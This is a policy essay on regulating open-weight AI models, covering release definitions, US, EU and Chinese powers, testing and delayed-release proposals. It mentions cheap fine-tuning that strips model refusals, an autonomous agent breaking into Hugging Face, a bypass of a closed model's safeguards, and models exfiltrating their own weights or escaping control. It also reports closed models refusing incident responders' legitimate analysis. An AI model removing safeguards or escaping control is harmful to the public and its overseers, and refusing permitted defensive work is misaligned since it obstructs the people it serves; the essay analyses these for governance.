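The OSI wrote its definition to protect users' freedom, and the EU wrote its test to decide which providers to exempt from some documentation requirements. Both are strict so that developers can't claim credit for openness they haven't delivered. If a treaty used either one to decide which models to restrict, that strictness would let developers avoid the restriction without making the weights any harder to download. A developer could withhold its training code to fall outside the OSI's definition, or add a licence clause for large companies to fall outside the EU's test.

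### Six cases

The table applies each text to six cases. It assumes that the free download has a permissive licence and comes with the information the EU requires, that the 500 researchers promise not to share the file, and that the compressed version is made from the freely downloadable model and offered on the same terms.

| Case | EU open-source test | US "published" | "Widely available" | OSI definition |
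|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free download | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with training code and data information |
| Download barred to some countries or large firms | No | Depends on the limits on copying | Yes | No |
| Weights given to 500 vetted researchers | No | No | Probably not | No |
| Stolen or leaked file | No | Unclear once posted publicly | Yes, once posted publicly | No |
| Compressed version | Yes | Yes | Yes, though NTIA's report left out small models | Only with training code and data information |
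| Closed model that customers fine-tune through a service | No | No | No | No |

A licence that forbids people to send copies to certain countries restricts further dissemination, so the weights are not published under the American definition. K3's licence lets everyone pass copies on and limits only what some companies do with them, so K3 probably is published. Someone determined to get the file can obtain it from a third person under either licence, so the difference has little practical effect on them.

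Weights shared under controlled access can also become public quickly. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied and were approved. About a week later somebody posted a link to the weights on an online forum, and people began sharing them freely. Meta's original decision would probably have fallen outside the definition in all four texts. But the leak made the weights available to much the same people as a free download would have.

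Under American law, stolen weights would have stayed under export control while the thief kept them private, because the Bureau of Industry and Security counted thieves among the people who can use a *closed* model. But the definition of "published" doesn't specify who has to make the technology available, so on a literal reading, a thief could remove a model from export control by posting it. Because the framework also exempted closed models weaker than the best published one, a single leak could have ended export controls on the weights of several other companies' models. A treaty could avoid this by requiring the developer's consent before any exemption for published weights applies.

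A leak still needs some response, because the public has the file whether or not the developer consented. The European Commission expects providers of models with systemic risk to report a serious incident if someone steals a model's weights or if the model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems.

Compression makes it unclear which file counts as the model. The most common method, quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits, which shrinks the file and usually reduces accuracy only slightly. K3's published file is 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits per weight, whereas a 16-bit version would be 5.6 terabytes. If Moonshot also has a more precise version, the published file is a compressed derivative, and a treaty that covered only the original weights might not cover the release. The Bureau of Industry and Security anticipated this problem for closed models that foreign companies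 trained on chips subject to American rules, and its controls still applied to those models after quantization or further training.

A distilled version of K3 with 8 billion parameters would fall outside the category of models that NTIA studied, but a quantized version would stay within it because it would keep all 2.8 trillion parameters.

The four texts agree that fine-tuning through a service does not release a model's weights. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains a customised version on its own machines, and the customer can use that version but never receives the file. The European Commission suggests that control over the weights may help to determine whether the provider or the customer made the modification. Customers can change a model's behaviour considerably this way, and may weaken its refusals, sometimes by accident. But the developer can inspect the examples first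 and switch off the result later. A treaty meant to cover this kind of fine-tuning should have a separate rule on access, because calling it a release of weights would obscure the developer's ability to switch the model off, which nobody has after a release.

### Publication, copying and hosting

Özcan and colleagues describe open-weight models as having "no undo button". Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to make a provider recall a model from the European market. The provider of a hosted model could comply within hours. Moonshot could take down K3's page just as quickly, but that would not affect the copies other people already had. Anyone with a one-gigabit connection can download the whole file in about three and a half hours, so a government that ordered removal the next morning would probably be too late.

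Research use shows how far open weights spread. Dunivin searched 21 million scientific articles for studies that had used language models. In the first half of 2026 he found about 45,000, and about 72 per cent of them had used at least one open-weight model family. Many of those researchers probably used a hosted version, so the figure does not measure the number of copies. Still, a recall would have to reach a large number of laboratories in many countries.

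An agreement should state whether it regulates the first publication of weights, later copying, or hosting, because governments can control some of these much more than others.

First publication is the easiest to regulate. One developer decides to do it, usually on a date chosen in advance, and officials can require tests or approval before then. Drafters need to define "first" carefully, though. The European Commission counts a model as placed on the market when a provider first offers it through a service or first uploads it to a public repository. If a treaty required only one review, when a model became available in any form, officials would have reviewed K3 on 16 July, when Moonshot could still have switched it off. Uploading the weights eleven days later would have needed no review, although that was the step nobody could reverse. Publishing the weights should trigger its own review,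 even if customers have been using the model for months.

A ban on copying weights after release would apply to everyone who held the file, including universities, companies and private individuals. Governments would have to search for illegal copies among ordinary file transfers, and other copies would remain in countries outside the agreement. Controls on copying make more sense for weights that are still closed. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to examine every proposed export of closed weights because a single diverted copy could spread across the world.

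Hosting is easier to control when a model is large. K3's weights alone would fill the memory of about twenty 80-gigabyte H100 chips, so few people can run the published version at home. The companies that can run it for thousands of customers are much easier to find, and Moonshot relies on this when it makes them sign agreements. Those agreements also give governments a way to intervene. Interconnected argues that if the US government put Moonshot on a sanctions list, American companies could no longer lawfully keep their contracts to host K3. The sanctions would stop those companies from selling access, but would not remove copies of the weights that people already have. Hosting rules also do little to control a small model that runs on a laptop.

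A treaty's rule on first publication could cover any act by which a developer gives people weights, or anything from which they can easily reconstruct the weights, if the developer cannot control further copying. The rule would apply to K3 regardless of its licence and to a download barred to some countries, but not to fine-tuning through a service. Giving the 500 researchers access would be covered if each of them took a copy home, even if they had all signed a promise not to share it, but not if they studied the model on the developer's own machines and could not take the file away.

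## Should open-weight models be exempt, treated alike or restricted more?

After states agree on what counts as publishing a model's weights, they must decide what a developer has to do before releasing them. Suppose two companies build models that score equally well on a hacking test. One sells access to its model, and the other plans to publish its weights. A government could test only the closed model, test both, or hold the open-weight model to a stricter standard. In August 2026 the US government reportedly chose to test only closed models.

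### What Washington exempted

President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that created a voluntary programme for reviewing advanced models before release. According to Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, the programme lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before they come out. On 4 August White House officials discussed the testing rules with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the officials had no plans to publish the rules. What the public knows about them therefore comes from anonymous sources.

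The reports all say that open-weight models will not go through the tests, but they describe the exemption differently. Two sources told Reuters that it applies to open-weight models generally, and CNA's *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* gives two American examples of open models, Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Llama. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people who gave a similar account. Bloomberg's sources stressed that Chinese open-weight models would escape testing, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) says that only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities would qualify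 for testing.

These accounts are compatible, because a programme that covers only closed American models excludes all open-weight models, wherever the developer is based, as well as closed Chinese models. American open-weight models are almost certainly exempt, since Ramkumar and Hess both explicitly report this and no other account contradicts them.

The tests are formally voluntary for developers of closed models too, but industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping them would be risky, particularly if safety problems emerged later. His sources also expected disputes over what "state-of-the-art" means. Xinhua adds that Washington might review open-weight models later if they became much more capable. If that is right, Washington has exempted today's open-weight models because they are weaker than the best closed ones, and the exemption could end when they catch up.

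The policy may change sooner. On 4 October Trump established a Super Intelligence Force and gave it 120 days, until around the beginning of February 2027, to recommend how to oversee AI, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Jay Clayton, who heads the force, has warned that people can use open-source models for "nefarious" purposes once developers release them, as Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports.

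### The case for leaving open weights alone

An industry letter of 24 July, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares open-weight models with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and is used by the US military. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that 235 companies had signed by early August, and quotes the letter's argument that closed models are not inherently safe because they can be breached or misused. Google and OpenAI signed even though they mainly sell access to closed models. Anthropic was the only leading American developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

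The signatories got a good example that same month, when an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of the model-sharing website Hugging Face. According to Commey, the company's staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker with leading closed models, which refused because the material contained real attack commands. The staff then finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. Running it on their own machines also kept the evidence inside the company.

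The incident shows that a closed model's safeguards can obstruct the people they are supposed to protect. It is less clear that it justifies general publication, because nobody has counted how often closed models refuse legitimate security work, and Commey suggests two remedies that don't require publication: a vetted private copy for organisations that run critical infrastructure, or an emergency mode for identified responders.

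Open weights also matter a great deal to people far from the large data centres. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Santana Gomes, 2026) cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and that 30 of them offer chips used for AI. Elsewhere, downloading a small model may be the only way to run one without sending data abroad. Santana Gomes argues that restrictions without an alternative would push users towards informal channels and foreign providers, where officials can see less. His evidence is indirect, and includes chip smuggling and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools. It shows that people evade rules on chips and office software, but not how many would obtain a dangerous model that no developer had published.

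Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research, because scientists can modify and study open-weight models more freely than closed ones (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026).

These are good reasons to want open-weight models and strong arguments against a general ban. They are much weaker arguments for skipping a test before publishing an exceptionally capable model, because GLM 5.2 would have been just as useful to Hugging Face if someone had tested it first.

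### Europe's partial exemption

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53(2) lifts the first two duties for models that meet the Act's test for free and open-source release. This makes sense because a company that has the weights and a description of the architecture needs less paperwork from the developer.

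The exemption does not apply to a model with systemic risk. Its provider has all four duties, and under Article 55 must also test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. DeepSeek-V3 falls below the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so it could qualify for the exemption if its licence met the conditions and the Commission did not designate it as having systemic risk. Llama 3.1 405B is above the threshold, so it is presumed to have systemic risk and cannot qualify unless Meta rebuts that presumption.

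The Act therefore favours open models when the stakes are low and treats both kinds alike when they are high. But some of the shared duties are much harder to meet for an open-weight model, because its developer can't see what most users do. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice acknowledges this difficulty and encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards before release and on warning the companies that will build on their models.

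The Act also does little to regulate anyone who later removes those safeguards. Santana Gomes points out that removing them takes negligible compute, far below the Commission's one-third threshold for modified models.

### The same tests for both kinds

In a post on Anthropic's website on 27 July, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he wants governments to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. Testers would look for risks from hacking, biological weapons and poor alignment, in which a model may pursue aims its developer did not intend. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei thinks open weights may well be riskier, because nobody can withdraw them or easily monitor their use, but he would rather find out by testing than assume it in a law.

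He disputes the industry letter's claim that wide access generally helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences would take years to produce and distribute. Software defenders are better placed because they can sometimes fix a flaw within days.

David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, called this proposal "a DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he predicts long waits for testing and a disadvantage against China, which he says would not adopt the same constraints. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, has argued that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours of completing its procedures. Both objections have some force, but they also apply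 to testing closed models. They are reasons to test quickly or not at all, rather than to test only closed models, which a company can still switch off.

The worry about China is stronger when one country acts alone. Amodei says testing would have to be global to work, with the Chinese government taking part, and thinks it might agree at least on biological weapons because they would endanger China too. An agreement between the two states would answer much of Sacks's objection if both sides kept it. Until then, a mandatory American test would apply mainly to American developers.

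Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this question, because it sells closed models and free alternatives limit what it can charge. Amodei's proposal would apply to Anthropic's own products, and he opposes banning American companies from using Chinese models. But a testing requirement that slowed cheaper rivals would still help Anthropic.

States that adopted equal treatment would have to specify how to test a model whose safeguards users can remove. Suppose the two companies' equally capable hacking models each refuse 99 per cent of requests to attack a real network. They would do equally well if tested as supplied. But anyone who downloads the open-weight model can train the refusals away, so testers should examine it without them. OpenAI did something similar before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, training it adversarially to see what misuse it might support. Testers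 should examine the closed model through the company's service, with whatever customisation the company offers customers.

A rule that set the same acceptable level of risk for both companies would then stop the open-weight release more often, even though it never mentioned open weights. In practice, equal treatment would be stricter for the most capable open models. Governments that find this unfair would have to argue that removable safeguards should count in full, which is hard to defend if the concern is a determined attacker.

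### The case for restricting open weights more

Tests will sometimes miss a dangerous ability, perhaps because the testers did not think of the right task or because someone later finds a better way of using the model. Nobody can recall published weights, so such an error is permanent for an open-weight model. A cautious government could reasonably demand a larger margin of safety before a developer publishes a model's weights than before it offers a hosted model, even if both models did equally well in the same tests.

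The margin matters more because safeguards can be removed. Researchers have repeatedly found that a small amount of further training can eliminate most of a model's refusals at very low cost. Özcan and colleagues add that users can weaken safeguards by accident while adapting a model for a harmless purpose, and that standard tests often miss the change.

Fine-tuning can also undo the safeguards of closed models. Santana Gomes cites experiments in which the same kind of training did this to both an open-weight model and a closed one that customers could fine-tune through a service. A rule on publishing weights would not prevent this in closed models. But the provider keeps control of the customised version, so the weakness is a better argument for supervising fine-tuning services than for relaxing the rules on open weights.

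The US government has considered harsher measures against Chinese developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), the Commerce Department discussed putting several of them on its Entity List, which would effectively have stopped American companies from using their models without a licence. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Such measures would hurt a developer's business but leave the published copies in circulation. A stricter rule meant to address the danger would apply to publication, whatever the developer's nationality.

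Any restriction also has drawbacks, which are harder to justify if a similar model is already public, because blocking another release then protects almost nobody. Researchers call the additional danger from one release its marginal risk, and much of the dispute is about how long a restriction would keep a capability out of attackers' reach.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

For each leading open-weight model, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, looked for a closed model that was about as good at hacking and measured the time between their releases. In July 2026 the gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten months in the institute's internal tests between January and September 2025, according to Commey's summary.

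The institute's evidence came from 70 narrow tasks and a handful of cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a longer attack. The institute calls the evidence from the ranges weaker. The results come from one evaluator and cover only hacking. An open-weight model that is five months behind in hacking could be much further behind, or closer, in planning a biological attack, so the five-month figure should not decide the rules for biology.

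Estimates of how far open-weight models lag in general abilities also vary. Epoch AI found in 2024 that they trailed the best closed models by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Its more recent estimate is about four months.

The institute also estimated, from advertised prices, that a long attempt on a cyber range using 100 million tokens would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The institute did not run the open-weight models through their developers' own services, so actual costs may differ, and a real attacker would have other expenses. Still, at the estimated prices, someone could make about seventy attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus.

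The current short lag shows how little one company or country can achieve by withholding a model alone. It is much weaker evidence of what several could achieve together, though supporters of exemption sometimes treat it as proof that withholding is pointless. If one developer decides in June not to publish a model, another may publish something similar by October. But the lag is short because developers are free to publish. An agreement that bound the main open-weight developers in both countries would also stop the October release, and the lag would grow.

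The lag is also measured between release dates, but few people can run a model as large as Kimi K3. Moonshot recommends using at least 64 AI chips for it.

Nobody has yet measured the added risk directly. Commey lists several missing quantities, including how long capable attackers take to find a substitute, how many attackers can act only because a model is public, and how quickly defenders turn access into working protection. Without these measurements, a four-month lag could mean a large added risk or a tiny one.

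### A model of withholding when rivals may release

Commey's mathematical model is meant to show what withholding weights achieves when people can get the same ability in other ways. It divides the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, distil a closed model or use a foreign release. Opportunistic attackers mostly use what is freely available. Defenders are the many companies, public bodies and volunteers who protect software.

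While a developer withholds a model, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each wait for an adequate substitute. Commey gives the two groups constant rates of success, λ_S for the adversaries and λ_D for the defenders, so their average waits are 1/λ_S and 1/λ_D years. A discount rate, ρ, makes access this year count for more than access in ten years' time. The discounted time that a group can expect to spend with the capability is then

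A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

Discounted access increases with λ, so withholding favours sophisticated adversaries over defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. In the baseline, Commey assumes λ_S = 0.95, λ_D = 0.70 and ρ = 0.35. Under these assumptions, the adversaries wait almost 13 months on average and the defenders about 17. The adversaries get 2.09 discounted years of access and the defenders 1.90, a difference of around two months.

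That alone doesn't make release the better choice. On the same assumptions, without the release, sophisticated adversaries have a 61 per cent chance of finding a substitute within a year, defenders have a 50 per cent chance, and opportunistic attackers have a roughly zero chance. Release raises all three to 100 per cent, so defenders gain more than sophisticated adversaries, but opportunistic attackers gain the most.

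The full model weighs these effects against each other. It adds the general benefits of access, the misuse that removable safeguards deter, the nuisance they cause to honest users, and a one-off cost for the fact that nobody can recall weights. Commey ran it on 2,048 combinations of assumptions and recorded which of four policies did best:

| Policy | Welfare in the baseline (higher is better) | Share of combinations in which it did best |
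|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then publication with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate publication with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Immediate publication with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Commey had no data to estimate the ranges and chose them for illustration, so the shares are not probabilities that a policy is right. With wider ranges, controlled access did best in 32.3 per cent of cases, close to the 33.4 per cent for immediate safeguarded publication. With narrower ranges, controlled access did best in only 7.7 per cent. It did best in 38.2 per cent of cases when opportunistic misuse was in the top quarter of its range, but in only 2.5 per cent when misuse was in the bottom quarter. Commey assumes throughout that more open policies bring larger general benefits, and identifies this as the model's most consequential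 structural assumption.

The argument that withholding backfires assumes that sophisticated adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do. This is plausible when the substitute is a stolen file, but much less so when a rival publishes a model openly, because a hospital and a criminal can download it on the same day. If such releases arrive every five and a half months on average, the middle of the British institute's range, both groups' rates of finding substitutes rise by about 2.2 a year. In Commey's baseline, the adversaries' advantage then shrinks from two months to about eight days. Frequent open releases by rivals therefore reduce both the protection withholding offers and the harm it does to defenders. The adversaries' advantage would persist if the published models were so large that only well-equipped attackers could run them.

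### Can either side simply inspect the weights?

Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, two AI governance researchers, argued in The Wire China after the Beijing summit that open-weight models are an unusually promising subject for US-Chinese cooperation. Researchers in either country can download the same file and check whether it meets a standard, so neither government has to trust the other or open its laboratories. Both governments also want open models to flourish, and a serious accident would probably turn the public in both countries against these models.

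The United States and China already test some open models for risks. America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested DeepSeek's models for unsafe behaviour, and a think tank linked to the Chinese government has evaluated 15 open coding models from China for misuse and other risks. Loke and Casper propose starting with a technical working group, which might later develop shared standards for high-risk open-weight models and perhaps limits for closed ones.

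Inspection can show what a developer published, but it can't control what people do with it afterwards. Suppose both states promise to allow publication only of models that refuse to help with nerve agents. A Chinese company publishes one, and American testers confirm within a day that it refuses. A week later, a stranger in a third country posts a modified version that does help. Neither state has broken its promise, but the agreement has failed to prevent the harm both had in mind. This limits what the joint work Loke and Casper argue for can achieve. It doesn't refute their case, since they accept that anyone can modify these models with little oversight.

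A better promise would cover what the published model can do after someone removes its refusals. Either side could check this too, by removing the refusals itself under secure conditions. A government that found a violation could not undo the release, but it would have evidence to bring to the other side before the next one. Developers who expected such a check would also have a reason to test honestly beforehand.

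Because open weights are easy to inspect, states may also be tempted to regulate only open-weight models. Amodei's greatest fear about China is a model trained in secret and given only to its army and security services. An agreement limited to open-weight models would not cover such a model or the most capable American closed models.

### Delay, testing and ceilings

States could allow developers to publish weights after a delay, rather than at once or never. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 and published the largest version's weights 264 days later. Most developers now publish sooner. DeepSeek, for example, published R1's weights on the day it announced the model.

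*Delayed release.* A delay is useful if selected defenders get the model first and finish protecting their systems before attackers find a substitute or the weights become public. Commey gives the chance of this as

μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place and τ is the length of the delay in years. In the baseline, μ is 2.5, so defenders take nearly five months on average, and the results are:

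| Delay | Chance that protection comes first |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 18% |
| 3 months | 42% |
| 6 months | 60% |
| 1 year | 70% |
| No publication | 72% |

On these invented but reasonable figures, a month's delay is too short to help much, and most of the benefit comes in the first six months. If attackers find substitutes quickly and defenders are slow, even a year helps little. Commey gives an example in which the chance is only 11 per cent. A treaty could therefore end the delay when defenders achieve certain results, such as tested repairs for the most widely used software, or by a fixed date at the latest, so that slow defenders could not postpone publication forever.

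Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness that let a developer release more as it shows that a model is safe. They observe that one company can now freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. A common test before release would fix this only if failing it had a consequence and every major developer had to take it. Testers would also need a deadline, partly to address Sacks's complaint about queues. If they missed it, the developer could offer the model as a hosted service, which it could still switch off, but would have to withhold the weights until the result arrived.

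The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that American companies get protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security, including against the theft and distillation of their models. In exchange, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent evaluators had approved them. The schedule would make American models easier to rely on, which the institute sees as a way to compete with China. But it could pressure evaluators to approve models, since a company whose model failed a test would miss its release date. The arrangement would be hard to copy in a treaty, because Chinese developers have little use for relief from American antitrust law.

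States could set a capability ceiling, forbidding developers to publish the weights of any model above a set level of ability in a few dangerous fields. The rule would not restrict other models, and developers could still sell supervised access to those above the ceiling. Of the intermediate rules, this one best fits the problem that release is irreversible, because it applies before publication and only to the abilities that states fear.

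The ceiling would need to be set below the level considered dangerous. Suppose experts judge that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 50 on some test, and that further training and better tools typically add 15 points to a published model within a year. The limit for publication should then be about 35. A model scoring 40 would be harmless on the day of release, as developers will point out, but its owner could not take it back once someone had raised its score to 55.

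If the ceiling rose whenever a more capable model became public, one developer outside the agreement, or one thief, could raise the limit for everyone. Negotiators will still be tempted by this rule, because a second model with the same dangerous capability adds little risk. The rule is reasonable for hacking, where defenders can adapt. For biological weapons, the ceiling should stay where it is even after a breach, because each further model gives more people a usable version and may be better or cheaper to run than the one already in circulation.

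## Who controls a model's release, and who answers for it afterwards?

A limit on the models that developers may publish would bind the states that agreed to it, but companies decide what to publish. A state can comply only if its own law gives officials some control over that decision. A state cannot use the lack of such a law as a defence, because Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars states from citing their internal law to justify breaking a treaty.

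A government needs four powers to control release. It must be able to require notice, since officials can't stop a release that they first hear about in the news. It must be able to test the model, and for an open-weight release it needs the weights themselves, so that testers can remove the refusals. It must also be able to delay publication while the tests run, and to forbid it if the model fails. At the beginning of December 2026 the United States, the European Union and China each had some of these powers:

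| Power | United States (federal) | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require notice | No general duty | Yes, above 10^25 FLOP | Yes, for public services and for listed technology going abroad |
| Test | Only if the developer agrees | Yes | Yes, for public services |
| Delay | Only through export licensing | No waiting period before release | Yes, until the developer has filed or registered |
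| Forbid | Only exports, on disputed authority | Yes, on the EU market | Yes, for public services; proposed for exports of some weights |

### Requests and one order in the United States

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up the voluntary testing programme. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether a model qualifies. They can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they plan to supply it to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners.

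The order gives officials none of the four powers. Under Section 3(c), the programme can't be read as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that could help someone design a biological virus would not qualify on that ground, and the tests reportedly exclude open-weight models. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump in September to publish the framework. A treaty partner would also want it published, because it can't rely on tests whose threshold is secret.

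Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could access two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from the rest at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

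Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the technique had found only a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

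Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions on which the letter rested. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets officials tell a particular company that it needs a licence when they see an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Commerce often sends such letters to chip exporters about specific customers. None had been as broad as this one, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

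It is doubtful that these provisions cover a hosted model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a customer sends a prompt and gets a reply, but never sees the weights, the architecture or the code. Commerce itself did not treat remote use of software as an export in opinions it issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014. A bill before Congress would grant authority over remote access, which suggests that current law does not. Commerce could argue that a customer can distil a model from its answers, so giving access amounts to handing over the technology. But the regulations exclude compiled programs from the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the source code from them. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

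On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He noted in his letter that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Soon afterwards he withdrew the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). In July the head of the export bureau told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the action and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

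So the American government can get a hosted model withdrawn worldwide in an evening, as long as the company obeys and no court intervenes. But an export rule would be a poor way to keep a promise about release, because it restricts only supply to foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, it could have kept serving Americans.

Open weights raise a different legal difficulty. Handing over weights probably does count as a transfer of technology, but the export rules exempt published material, so Commerce would have to write to the developer before publication. The developer could reply that the exemption also covers material it is about to publish. A court might well agree, because the exemption reflects the constitutional protection of free speech.

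Trump and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It adds no legal power. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four commitments: controls that monitor models during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the rest. The accord does not appoint an auditor or specify a common test, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. None of the commitments requires a company to tell the government about a release or wait for an answer. According to the text, turning them into law may make sense "over time". Until then, a signatory that ignores them breaks no law, unless it has made the same promise in a contract or misled its investors.

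Congress could create the missing powers, and several proposals would do so:

- The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that poses "an imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026)).
- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems whose training cost more than $100 million in computing and, if the operator offers them to others, that earned it at least $500 million in the previous year.
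- Anthropic's own draft bill would require Commerce to ask a federal judge to halt a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) gives the test as a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

The proposals suit hosted models better than open weights. A developer that gives its weights away is unlikely to earn $500 million from them. An "imminent" or "near-term" risk is also hard to prove before publication, when nobody outside the company has used the model. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have been working on a broader power to block unsafe models, but on 4 December AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing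 AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on what a final law would contain.

### Market access in the European Union

The EU has the clearest powers on paper. Providers must notify the European Commission when a model reaches 10^25 FLOP, so officials will often know about it before its release. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate the model and demand access to it, including its source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability on the market, or withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

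The Act has no licensing stage. A developer that has notified the Commission and done its own assessment can publish the weights without waiting for a reply, so the Commission can prevent a dangerous release only if it identifies the danger and finishes its procedure before the developer publishes.

The power is also limited to the Union's market. If the Commission restricted a French company's model, the company could in principle block European downloads and publish everywhere else. The United States has the reverse problem, because an export rule restricts foreigners' access but not domestic release. A treaty that banned publication everywhere would require new law in both the Union and the United States.

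### Filing and registration in China

China's main regulatory duties for generative AI fall on companies that offer it to the public in mainland China, according to Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express. Some of these companies must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before launch, and regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms. Zhao doubts that publishing weights alone counts as providing a service to the public. If it doesn't, a developer that would need clearance to offer a model in a chatbot could publish the model's weights without that clearance.

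Export law may close that gap. On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control catalogue, which would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters had to start registering transfers of all 40 immediately, before the catalogue was final. Registration applies when a company licenses listed technology abroad, transfers ownership of it abroad or comes under foreign control. It also applies to exports that have begun but not finished, a rule that, read literally, might cover a model that people abroad are still downloading.

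China's draft export controls would write a compute threshold for frontier models into law. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists the proposed criteria, which include 10^26 FLOP of training compute, two trillion parameters, and a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. Training on important Chinese data would be a separate ground for control. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would be covered if meeting any one criterion is enough, but might not be if a model must meet them all. DeepSeek-V3 is well below both the compute and the parameter figures. The controls would not apply to online access, even for a model whose weights need a licence to leave the country.

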